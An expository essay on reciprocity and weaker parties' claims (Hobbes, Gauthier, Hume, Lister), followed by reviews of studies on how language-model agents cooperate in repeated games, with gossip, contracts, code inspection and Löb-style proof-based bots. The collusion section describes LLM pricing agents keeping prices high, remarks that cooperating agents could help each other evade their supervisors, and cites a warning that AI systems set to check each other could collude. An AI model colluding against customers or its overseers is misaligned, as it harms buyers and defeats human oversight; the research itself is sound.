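In Rawls's original position, the parties don't know which generation they belong to. Rawls first assumed that they cared about their descendants, and later had them choose the savings rate they would want earlier generations to have followed. Either way, a future generation's claim no longer depends on anything it can do for the present one.

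### Conquered peoples

A conquered people is not weak by nature. Its members can work, bargain and bear grudges, and they may have been the stronger side a generation earlier.

Hobbes describes a ruler who defeats his enemies in war and spares their lives on condition that they obey him. Hobbes thought that a promise made from fear was binding, so once the conquered have given their word, they owe obedience and can expect protection in return. But prisoners kept in chains have promised nothing, so he thought they could justly kill their master. On his account, a conqueror who wants more than forced labour must offer the conquered something, but it can be little more than survival.

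Gauthier tried to rule out bargains of this kind. In his story, masters tired of paying for coercion offer to free their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them willingly. Both sides would benefit. But once the coercion stops, the former slaves have no reason to keep terms that only the coercion made attractive. He concluded that people will reliably keep an agreement only if nobody enters it with gains made by worsening the other side's position. This condition protects a conquered people if the victors want their willing cooperation, but not if the victors want their land empty.

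Hume's remarks about the American Indians show the same difficulty. He writes that the Europeans' great superiority "tempted us to imagine ourselves" as far above the Indians as people are above animals, and so to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording suggests he thought the Europeans had misjudged the gap. But if they had judged it correctly, his theory would have entitled the Indians to gentle treatment but not to their land.

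Hume's example of women involves coalitions. He says that men everywhere, when united, are strong enough to keep women in slavery, but that women are commonly able to "break the confederacy" by their charm and skill. This resembles Hobbes's point that weak people can combine against the strong. But the strong can combine too, and a victor can disarm and scatter a defeated population before it organises. Coalitions also need members who can plan together, so they do not help infants or people not yet born.

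Victors may restrain themselves because they could later lose. Suppose that restraint means giving up 1 unit of benefit a year, and that similar restraint by the other side would be worth 20 units a year to them if they became the weaker side. Restraint is then worthwhile in expectation only if the chance of a reversal is above one in twenty and the other side would reciprocate. Both conditions become less likely as the conquest becomes more complete.

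Lister argues that the victors would have to ask whether the other side would share fairly if their positions were reversed. He applies this test to rich and poor countries. A rich country cannot excuse its failure to share by pointing to other rich countries that don't, because only whether the poor ones would have shared matters. He adds that equal sharing requires institutions that assure each side that the other will comply. Until these exist, the stronger country has a duty to help create them. It also has duties not to harm others, to give aid and to repair past damage, and none of these three duties depends on reciprocity.

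### What a weaker party can claim

| | Person severely disabled from birth | Future generations | Conquered people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mutual advantage** | Nothing in her own right, though relatives or a convention may protect her | Enough to keep the next generation cooperating | Terms that reflect their usefulness and power to resist |
| **Fair return for contributions** | A return for whatever she gives | Little, since they give the present nothing | Equal terms for any cooperation they take part in |
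| **Reciprocity among the willing (Lister)** | A full share, if she is capable of mutual recognition | Probably fair treatment, since they are unable and not unwilling | Equal terms under shared institutions, and help in creating them |
| **Becker's virtue of reciprocity** | A fitting return, with other virtues covering the rest | A return for what the present inherited | Reparation, and no revenge for having fought |
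| **Impartiality** | A full claim | A full claim, weighed against those of the living | A full claim, whatever the military outcome |

A party with no claim of justice can still appeal to humanity, which Hume and Lister both regard as a real duty. It mainly loses the standing to demand things beyond relief from suffering, such as property, a vote or an equal share of what the society produces. Jonathan Quong brings humanity closer to justice by arguing that the state may force people to fulfil their duty of aid, so help for severely disabled people need not depend on others' goodwill. But the duty would still be limited to aid, so a people who were already well fed and kindly treated could be entitled to nothing more.

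## How language-model agents respond to cooperation and defection

Companies have begun to let language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, shop, negotiate and order supplies for people. The other party may also be a language model. Language models don't need food or shelter, but they can make each move depend on the other party's last one. Researchers can test whether they do by having them play thousands of games.

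*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. One of the games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before each move, a model received the rules, the number of rounds and all earlier moves. Neutral letters stood for the two options so that models would not react to a word like "defect".

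The models behaved much the same in games of coordination and competition, but very differently in games of cooperation. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, cooperated 1.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, a large Anthropic model.

### Response rates and the last round

A model's overall rate of cooperation is a poor measure of reciprocity, because it depends on the opponents. In a ten-round game, tit-for-tat cooperates ten times with a player who always cooperates and once with a player who always defects. Affonso therefore also measured how often each model cooperated after the other player had cooperated and after the other player had defected:

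| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Opus 4.6 played much like tit-for-tat, while GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what the other player did. Llama 3.3 cooperated more often after the other player defected than after it cooperated, a pattern that no standard strategy follows.

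Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they forgave fewer than 3% of defections, and calls most of the Claude models strict reciprocators because they forgave 4% to 9%. The distinction is weak, since GPT-4.1 forgave only 1.5% and still counts as a strict reciprocator. All of these rates are also far below the one in three defections that a player can safely forgive in a long game with these payoffs. If two players each forgave 4.5% of defections, one accidental defection would lead to about 21 retaliations on average, more than could fit in a ten-round game.

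Since the models knew which round was the last, by backward induction they should have defected throughout. According to Affonso, people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds. Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of last rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of the games through the ninth round, but never in the tenth. Against tit-for-tat or grim, the best play is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. Gemini's play also resembles that of the self-interested player in Kreps and colleagues' model, who imitates tit-for-tat until near the end.

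Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, noting that fairness and mutual benefit appear in its written reasoning even in the last round. But a tit-for-tat player would also cooperate in 57% of last rounds if its opponents had cooperated in 57% of ninth rounds. The model may have played the last round like any other, and Affonso acknowledges that it may not have applied backward induction.

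The most capable models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with one trial per combination of model, game and opponent. The other 16 models also played each other, with five trials per combination. Anthropic's small models cooperated about 30 percentage points less than its large ones, and some of that gap may come from the different opponents. Affonso's trial counts are also inconsistent, with 54,560 for one of the experiment's two parts and 51,906 for both together.

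Cooperation rates also seem to change from one model generation to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. These figures are therefore a weak guide to how models released since then will play.

### Reciprocity and persistence

Response rates pooled over many rounds can make a player look like a reciprocator even if he ignores his partner. Suppose Row repeats his own last move 90% of the time and switches 10% of the time, whatever Column does. Column plays tit-for-tat. Over a long game, the rounds divide as follows:

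| Previous round | Share of rounds | Row cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 45% | 90% |
| Row cooperated, Column defected | 5% | 90% |
| Row defected, Column cooperated | 5% | 10% |
| Both defected | 45% | 10% |

After Column cooperates, Row cooperates with probability (45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1)/50, or 82%, compared with 18% after she defects. Column is copying Row, so when she has just cooperated, he was probably cooperating already. Her copying makes him appear to reward and punish her.

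The solution is to compare only cases in which Row's own last move was the same. After he has cooperated, he cooperates again 90% of the time whether or not she did, so her move makes no difference. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) separated the two influences this way in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. They measured reciprocity as how much higher a player's cooperation rate is after the partner cooperates than after the partner defects, averaged over the player's own last move. They measured persistence as how much higher the rate is after the player has cooperated than after the player has defected, averaged over the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat would score 100 points for reciprocity and 0 for persistence, and Row in the example would score 0 and 80.

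Han and colleagues had five commercial models play 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a copy of itself:

| Model | Reciprocity (points) | Persistence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 28.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 14.1 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 16.9 | 57.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | −9.5 | 74.9 |

All five models' choices depended more on their own last move than on their partner's, though for Claude Haiku the difference was small. Han and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of judging reciprocity only from rounds where the two players made different moves. Grok responded positively to its partner's cooperation, yet it cooperated about 50 percentage points more often after being exploited than after exploiting its partner. This difference equals persistence (the tendency to repeat one's own last move) minus reciprocity,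 so it can be positive even when a model reciprocates.

Some of the persistence may come from the instructions. Han and colleagues told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish", and kept that instruction for the whole game. If one instruction makes a model always cooperate and the other makes it always defect, its last move will perfectly predict its next one, even if it has no tendency to repeat itself. Qwen, which had the highest persistence, also reacted most strongly to these instructions, although, oddly, it cooperated much more when told that it was selfish.

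Persistence alone can hardly explain Affonso's figures for Opus 4.6. The model opened with cooperation in nearly every game, and some of its opponents defected whatever it did. If it had only been repeating its own previous move, it would have kept cooperating with them, and its rate of cooperation after an opponent's defection would have been far above 4.5%. The pooled rates can't show whether it copies the opponent's last move, like tit-for-tat, or defects for the rest of the game after one defection, like grim. To find out, one would need its rate of cooperation in rounds where an opponent had returned to cooperating and the model itself had just defected.

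Han and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to test whether the size of the payoffs matters. They described the game as a criminal interrogation with penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, and multiplied all four by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this scaling shouldn't affect how anyone plays. But Grok's rate of cooperation varied between 27% and 91%, and the other models' rates varied by 8 to 24 percentage points, often in different directions. Grok's opening moves varied just as much, so the variation didn't arise from how the games unfolded. A model that reciprocates when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 may therefore behave differently in the same game with thousands of dollars at stake.

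The study also gives reason to distrust labels such as "tit-for-tat" for a model's behaviour. Han and colleagues used a classifier to match each player's ten moves to the closest of four simple strategies. Of the sequences it labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% exactly matched none of the four.

### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what would make models cooperate, starting with games played for a single round. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The games were a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the traveller's dilemma, in which two players name a price and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points.

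In a single round, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, though less often in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one of several arrangements to the game. With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners each round and saw the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved. The other two arrangements were mediators and contracts, which the players proposed and voted on.

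The table shows the average payoff on a scale from 0%, which is what everyone gets if all defect, to 100%, which is what everyone gets if all cooperate. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the models that scored best became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single round only | 7.2% | 2.1% |
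| Repetition | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32.1% | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 22.7% | not measured |
| Mediator | 69.5% | 100% |
| Contract | 80.1% | 99.9% |

With repetition, the models achieved 77% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89% in the trust game, but only about a third in the other two games. Raising the chance of another round from 0.7 to 0.9 made little difference in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, both grim trigger and tit-for-tat need a chance of only 0.5 to sustain cooperation, so cooperation was a possible equilibrium at both values. Human players, though, usually cooperate more as the chance rises, even above that threshold.

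A mediator is a third party that announces its rule beforehand and moves on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Suppose the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate but defects for a player who delegates alone. Row then never does worse by delegating. If Column delegates, Row gets 3 by delegating and at most 1 by refusing. If Column doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for Row, which is what he would have done anyway.

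A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose each player agrees to pay the other 3 points if the other cooperates. The table becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Now each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel out.

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all of these arrangements can support full cooperation in equilibrium, so theory alone doesn't explain why mediators and contracts did best. They probably did so partly because they require less of each player. In repeated play, Row has to choose a strategy for the whole game and guess Column's. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, so he may defect if he expects her to. Under a good contract, he doesn't need to guess what she will do. The group also needs only one good proposal,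 and in most of the games at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when delegating was in their interest, which helps explain why contracts did better than mediators until those two models became rare.

Both arrangements also depend on outside enforcement. The experimenters' software carried out every payment and delegated move. Outside the experiment, someone has to hold the money or make the loser pay, a job Hobbes gave to the ruler. The gains may also differ between models. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% on the scale above, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%.

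The rise in cooperation from 58.7% to 99.2% is encouraging because repeating a game doesn't require an enforcer. Cooperation increased as the models that did badly became rare. The simulation changed only how common each of the six models was, so the increase doesn't mean that any model learned to cooperate.

Language models cooperated at high rates in Affonso's repeated games but almost always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which took part in both experiments, cooperated in roughly 70% of Affonso's trials and defected in the single rounds. When Tewolde and colleagues added repetition, their models also cooperated often. Because the models and the instruction to maximise points stayed the same, that change is good evidence that the prospect of later rounds matters. The models often gave self-interest as their reason for cooperating, as instrumental reciprocators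 would.

The prospect of later rounds can't explain why Opus 4.6 cooperated in a known final round. The instructions may matter more in that case. In Affonso's example prompt, the model is given the rules and asked for a choice, but is not told to maximise its own score. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so at scale, so it is uncertain how much the model would still cooperate if told to win as many points as possible.

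### Gossip among strangers

Reputation was the least effective arrangement in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment. Models defected against 80% to 100% of partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They did worse with the fuller record, even though a player needs it to tell a justified defection from a selfish one.

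Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had more success by letting agents talk about each other. Their main game is a version of Nowak and Sigmund's helping game in which no two agents meet more than once, so the recipient can never repay the donor. After each meeting the recipient posts a public message about the donor, in one of five tones ranging from praise to harsh criticism. Later partners can read it before deciding whether to help. Zhu and colleagues told every agent to pursue its own long-term gain, and ran the game with eight models, with and without the messages:

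| Model | Donors who gave, without gossip | Donors who gave, with gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Without gossip, future partners cannot learn that an agent refused to give, so a self-interested agent should never give. Six of the eight models never did. With truthful gossip, giving can be an equilibrium if the weight agents place on future payoffs is at least the cost of giving divided by the benefit to the recipient. The same threshold applies when two fixed partners play this game repeatedly.

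The models Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models followed this logic most closely. When the game had a known last round, they mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some chat models gave anyway. The reasoning models also gave more when future payoffs counted for more. In Tewolde and colleagues' reputation games, by contrast, raising the chance of another round tended to reduce cooperation, and nobody has a good explanation for that yet.

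The wording of the messages seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents which number meant approval, and even then several models did worse. A written message can include both what the donor did and the writer's opinion of it, which can help a group agree on a standard. This may be why gossip worked better than Tewolde and colleagues' lists of past moves, but that is only a guess because the experiments differ in other ways too. For example, Tewolde and colleagues mixed six models, while Zhu and colleagues compared the models one at a time.

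Zhu and colleagues also tested agents that lie. They added two that always refused to give, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped giving to the two. Although Zhu and colleagues described the game as endless, the scores imply that each agent made only four decisions as a donor, so an honest reputation brought rewards quickly and a patient liar had little time to build up a good name and then exploit it. They also ran each version five times, and the results for the three least cooperative models varied widely between runs.

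### Cooperation at other people's expense

In Tucker's story, the prosecutor offers the prisoners a deal because he would lose a conviction if they cooperated with each other. Two shops that sell the same goods can face the same dilemma, in which charging a high price is cooperating and undercutting is defecting. A shop that answers a price cut with its own is playing tit-for-tat, and the better this deters undercutting, the more customers pay. Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a possible misuse of their work. Sellers who delegated their pricing to a shared mediator would be forming a cartel.

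Pricing programs can learn to do this without a mediator. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published simulations in which simple programs set prices for competing firms and learned by trial and error which prices earned most. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the others cut theirs too, and then all of them gradually returned to the high price. The temporary price war made the original cut unprofitable, so permanent retaliation was unnecessary.

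The economists Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin later argued that prices in such simulations can also stay high because the programs stop experimenting too early to learn that undercutting would be profitable. This would still harm customers, but it would not be reciprocity. Calvano and colleagues' test, in which they forced a price cut, helps distinguish the two, because stopping experimentation early doesn't explain why a program would punish a rival's price cut and then return to high prices.

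Those programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which limits the danger in a real market, but language models need far less. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms and instructed them to seek long-run profit. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions noticeably raised or lowered prices. The agents mentioned the risk of a price war in their written plans, and the researchers found evidence that this concern helped keep prices up.

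Competition law has difficulty with such cases. In the United States, firms that agree to fix prices commit a crime, but a firm may usually set a high price on its own because it expects its rivals to do the same. If two shops each buy a pricing agent and tell it only to make money, there may be no agreement to find. Affonso found that developers' models differ widely in how much they cooperate, so two sellers who switched to a more cooperative model might also raise their prices without either intending it.

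Agents that cooperate well with each other could also cause harm that doesn't involve prices, for example by helping each other evade the people who supervise them.

A designer can't easily encourage useful cooperation among agents without also making collusion easier, because both depend on agents noticing defections and expecting to meet again. A public log of each agent's dealings would help honest traders avoid cheats, but it would also show colluding sellers which of them had cut prices. Denmark's competition authority had this problem with human sellers in 1993, when it began publishing individual firms' prices for ready-mixed concrete in the hope that buyers would use them to bargain. Within a year, prices had risen by 15% to 20%, and economists who studied the case concluded that publishing the figures had probably helped the firms stop undercutting each other.

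## Cooperation among agents that can inspect each other

Tit-for-tat needs more than one round because it responds to the other player's previous move. Two agents who meet only once could still cooperate conditionally if each could see beforehand how the other makes decisions. People can do this to some extent, since they can often tell whether someone will keep a bargain. Computer programs could in principle do it much better, because one program can take another's code as input.

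### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to explain why self-interested people would keep an agreement when they could gain by breaking it. He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits him most, so he defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she recognises as similarly disposed and defects against everyone else.

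How well she does depends on how often she recognises them. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Otherwise they both defect. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward one for her own kind, so that he exploits her. Let r be the fraction of people who are constrained maximisers, and let T, R, P and S be 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Everyone gets 1/3 from mutual defection. Cooperation adds 1/3 to that, being exploited takes 1/3 away, and exploiting someone adds 2/3. The expected payoffs are therefore

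constrained: 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

straightforward: 1/3 + 2rq/3

Constraint pays better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which means

p/q > (1 + r)/r.

If half the population is constrained, p/q must exceed 3. With p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, for example, the ratio is 4.5, and constrained maximisers average 0.45 against 0.40 for straightforward ones. If q rises to 0.3, both average about 0.43 and the advantage disappears. Constrained maximisers need to be better at recognising each other when they are rare:

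| Share who are constrained | p/q needed with payoffs 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | p/q needed with payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6.5 |
| 25% | 5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, points out that this calculation ignores the possibility that one constrained maximiser exploits another by accident. If each independently recognises the other 90% of the time, both do so in 81% of meetings, and in 18% one cooperates while the other defects. Franssen's main objection is that the argument may apply only to one person joining a population that simply follows rules. This may matter because, under the formula with p at 0.9 and q at 0.2, constraint is advantageous only if more than about 29% of the others are already constrained, so in a population of straightforward maximisers who are all choosing for themselves, nobody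 has a reason to change first.

A second difficulty arises after the players recognise each other's dispositions. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh summarises the argument that it is rational to acquire the disposition because of its benefits, and then rational to act on it. But once Column is sure that Row will cooperate, she would gain by defecting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of why either player should expect the other to carry out an intention when ignoring it would be beneficial. The philosopher Peter Danielson avoided the problem by asking how to design an agent that would do well against many others, since a designer can build an agent that is unable to reconsider.

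### Programs that read each other

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give the example of two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to give away. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar. Each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3 units per dollar, and presumably doesn't care about the other town's streets. In thousands of units, this gives a prisoner's dilemma:

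| | Fund 2 gives to climate | Fund 2 gives to its town |
|---|---|---|
| **Fund 1 gives to climate** | 40, 40 | 20, 50 |
| **Fund 1 gives to its town** | 50, 20 | 30, 30 |

Since this is their last money, neither fund can respond later. But suppose each fund hands the decision to a program that receives the other program's code before choosing. In this new game, the funds' moves are the programs they submit. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player could gain by changing only its own program.

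The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both funds submit it, each gets 40. A fund that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 30, so neither has a reason to change. Defecting is still the better move whatever the other fund does, but both funds cooperate in a single round because neither can change its program without changing the other program's response.

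This equilibrium is fragile because an extra space or a renamed variable would cause mutual defection. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the funds' programs might have to differ anyway, for instance because each contains code about its own causes.

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both do this, each simulation starts another and neither ever finishes. Caspar Oesterheld solved this in 2019 with a program that cooperates outright 1% of the time and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. Two such programs go through about 100 levels of simulation on average until one cooperates outright, and that answer passes back up through every level. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a program that always defects against this one gets 5 in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.04, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

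### Cooperating because of a proof

Another approach is for a program to look for a proof that the other program will cooperate. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds one. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later studied a version that looks only at proofs up to a fixed length, and called it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Nobody can exploit such a program as long as its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will too.

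It's harder to see what happens when two of these programs meet. The first seems to need a proof that the second will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on, which no finite proof could contain. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, removes the difficulty. Write □P for "the system can prove P". Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, give the theorem in this form:

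□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. The proof uses a self-referential sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can prove what L states, and it can also prove that L is provable by checking the proof. So it can prove P, and by the theorem's assumption P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P, which is what L states. So L is provable, and therefore P is too.

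Consider two programs, A and B, which may be written quite differently. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it. Let P be the statement "A and B both cooperate".

1. If P has a proof, then there is a proof that B cooperates and a proof that A cooperates.
2. A would find the first of these and cooperate, and B would find the second and cooperate. So if P has a proof, P is true.
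3. Steps 1 and 2 rely only on what the two programs' code does, so the system can prove them. This gives □(□P → P).
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
5. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

The regress never starts because step 2 is only about what would follow if a proof existed. Critch showed that the argument still works when proof length is limited, as long as the limit k is large enough, though the result gives no specific threshold.

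Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when DupocBot plays CupodBot, which Critch and colleagues had left open. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and DupocBot follows the same rule with the two moves swapped, defecting unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues use a proof system that treats the names of the two moves alike, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. DupocBot therefore finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates exactly when CupodBot finds a proof that DupocBot defects, so either both searches succeed or both fail. They can't both succeed, because CupodBot would then defect after DupocBot had proved that it cooperates. Both bots therefore play their default moves, and DupocBot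 scores 5 by defecting while CupodBot scores 0 by cooperating.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate, so by the same symmetry two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though they cooperate by default.

DupocBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 when it could score 5 by defecting. Bárász and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect in this case. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. The second condition may be impossible to prove when proofs are limited to length k. To cooperate with a copy of itself, PrudentBot must prove that the copy's search for a proof would fail against a program that always defects. Proving that a search through all proofs of length k fails may require a proof longer than k, but nobody yet knows whether it does. Duclaux and colleagues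 show that PrudentBot cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot if the proof is short enough, and that otherwise both programs defect in each pairing.

### Seeing only part of the other program

An agent usually won't know another agent's full code. It may have tested the other agent on some questions, or know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by having each program assign probabilities to the programs the other player might have submitted. A program cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with is at least a certain threshold, which they call *caution*. They measure transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about the other that is removed by the information it receives, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

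The eight programs tested included DupocBot, CupodBot, a permanent defector and an unconditional cooperator, and the payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. In one version the signal depended on how similarly programs behaved, and in the other on how similar their code was. At every reported level of caution, full cooperation became an equilibrium at some level of transparency and remained one at every higher level. With caution at 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about code. With caution at 0.8, the threshold for signals about behaviour was 0.48. When programs cooperated only if they were certain, full cooperation required full transparency.

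In simulations where the programs that scored best became more common, every population at or above the critical transparency reached full cooperation. None below it did, and most of those ended in mutual defection.

These surprisingly low thresholds are for programs that already had a complete list of the eight possible opponents, and real agents have no such list. The results also assume one answer to the open question about the length of proofs. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but not through a single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues see the effect partly as a danger, because AI systems assigned to check each other could use the same information to collude.

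### Language models that submit code

Proofs about other people's programs are hard to use in practice. Lin and colleagues note that no method can predict what every program will do, and that a neural network's behaviour is hard to infer from its millions of parameters. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code. The top three entries ignored the code and chose at random.

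Language models can read code without proving anything about it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, o4-mini was still right 84.2% of the time, so it wasn't simply recognising the names of famous strategies.

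Constrained maximisers could do well in Gauthier's game if a model recognised them this accurately. If it judged both dispositions correctly 88% of the time, p would be about 0.77 and q would be 0.12, a ratio of more than 6. But the test is easier than recognising dispositions. Tit-for-tat and an unconditional cooperator both cooperate for ten rounds with someone who always cooperates, so a model can score well without telling them apart. The people who wrote the 239 programs also weren't trying to mislead a reader.

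Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs that played against each other. In each of ten stages, each agent submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing its next program, each agent saw the other's last program and the results. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third group to use deception where it helped. They ran every pairing ten times.

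The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. Agents of every kind generally did best against the cooperative ones, which lost a moderate amount to the other two kinds. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage, then much less. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also became simpler and ended up as variants of tit-for-tat. The agents still took each other's programs into account when writing their own, since another model classified only 9.9% of later programs as showing no response to the opponent's previous one.

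So although the agents could have cooperated by inspecting code during play, they mostly returned to ordinary direct reciprocity. They could do this because each stage had ten rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models could cooperate in a single round.

In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma with a changing population, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on how common each type was at the start. In a second game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins of two colours. Each player had a colour, gained 1 point for taking any coin, and lost 2 when the other player took a coin of that colour. In this game, the agents told only to maximise their score took over whatever the starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three kinds of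 agent and did not check whether some other program would have done better.

Glass used nine strategies written in plain English instead of code. One player at a time decided whether to split a sum or keep it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies to work out which choice the decider's strategy implied. The strategy "share if and only if the other would share with me" came first, always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. The payoffs favoured this result, since receiving one share made up for giving about five.

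### Whether this is still reciprocity

A reciprocator responds to how the other party has acted. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself checks only whether the other program's code matches its own, so it defects even against an unconditional cooperator. DupocBot is closer to a reciprocator because it returns cooperation for cooperation, but it responds to cooperation that hasn't happened yet.

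One could reply that submitting a program is itself an act. Row binds himself to cooperate on certain terms, and Column responds as she might to a signed contract. This seems right where people choose the programs and can't withdraw them, but it is less convincing for a disposition that nobody chose.

The difference matters when someone's past conduct differs from their future conduct. Suppose Jonas built Mira's house last summer, but she can see that he will cheat her in their last deal this summer. Under a rule based on inspection, she should defect, while gratitude gives her a reason to repay him for the house. If he has never helped her but would have, she should cooperate under the inspection rule, but a reciprocator has nothing to return. Lister's test for rich and poor countries also depends on what the other side would do, so some theories of justice already use reciprocity in this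 hypothetical sense.

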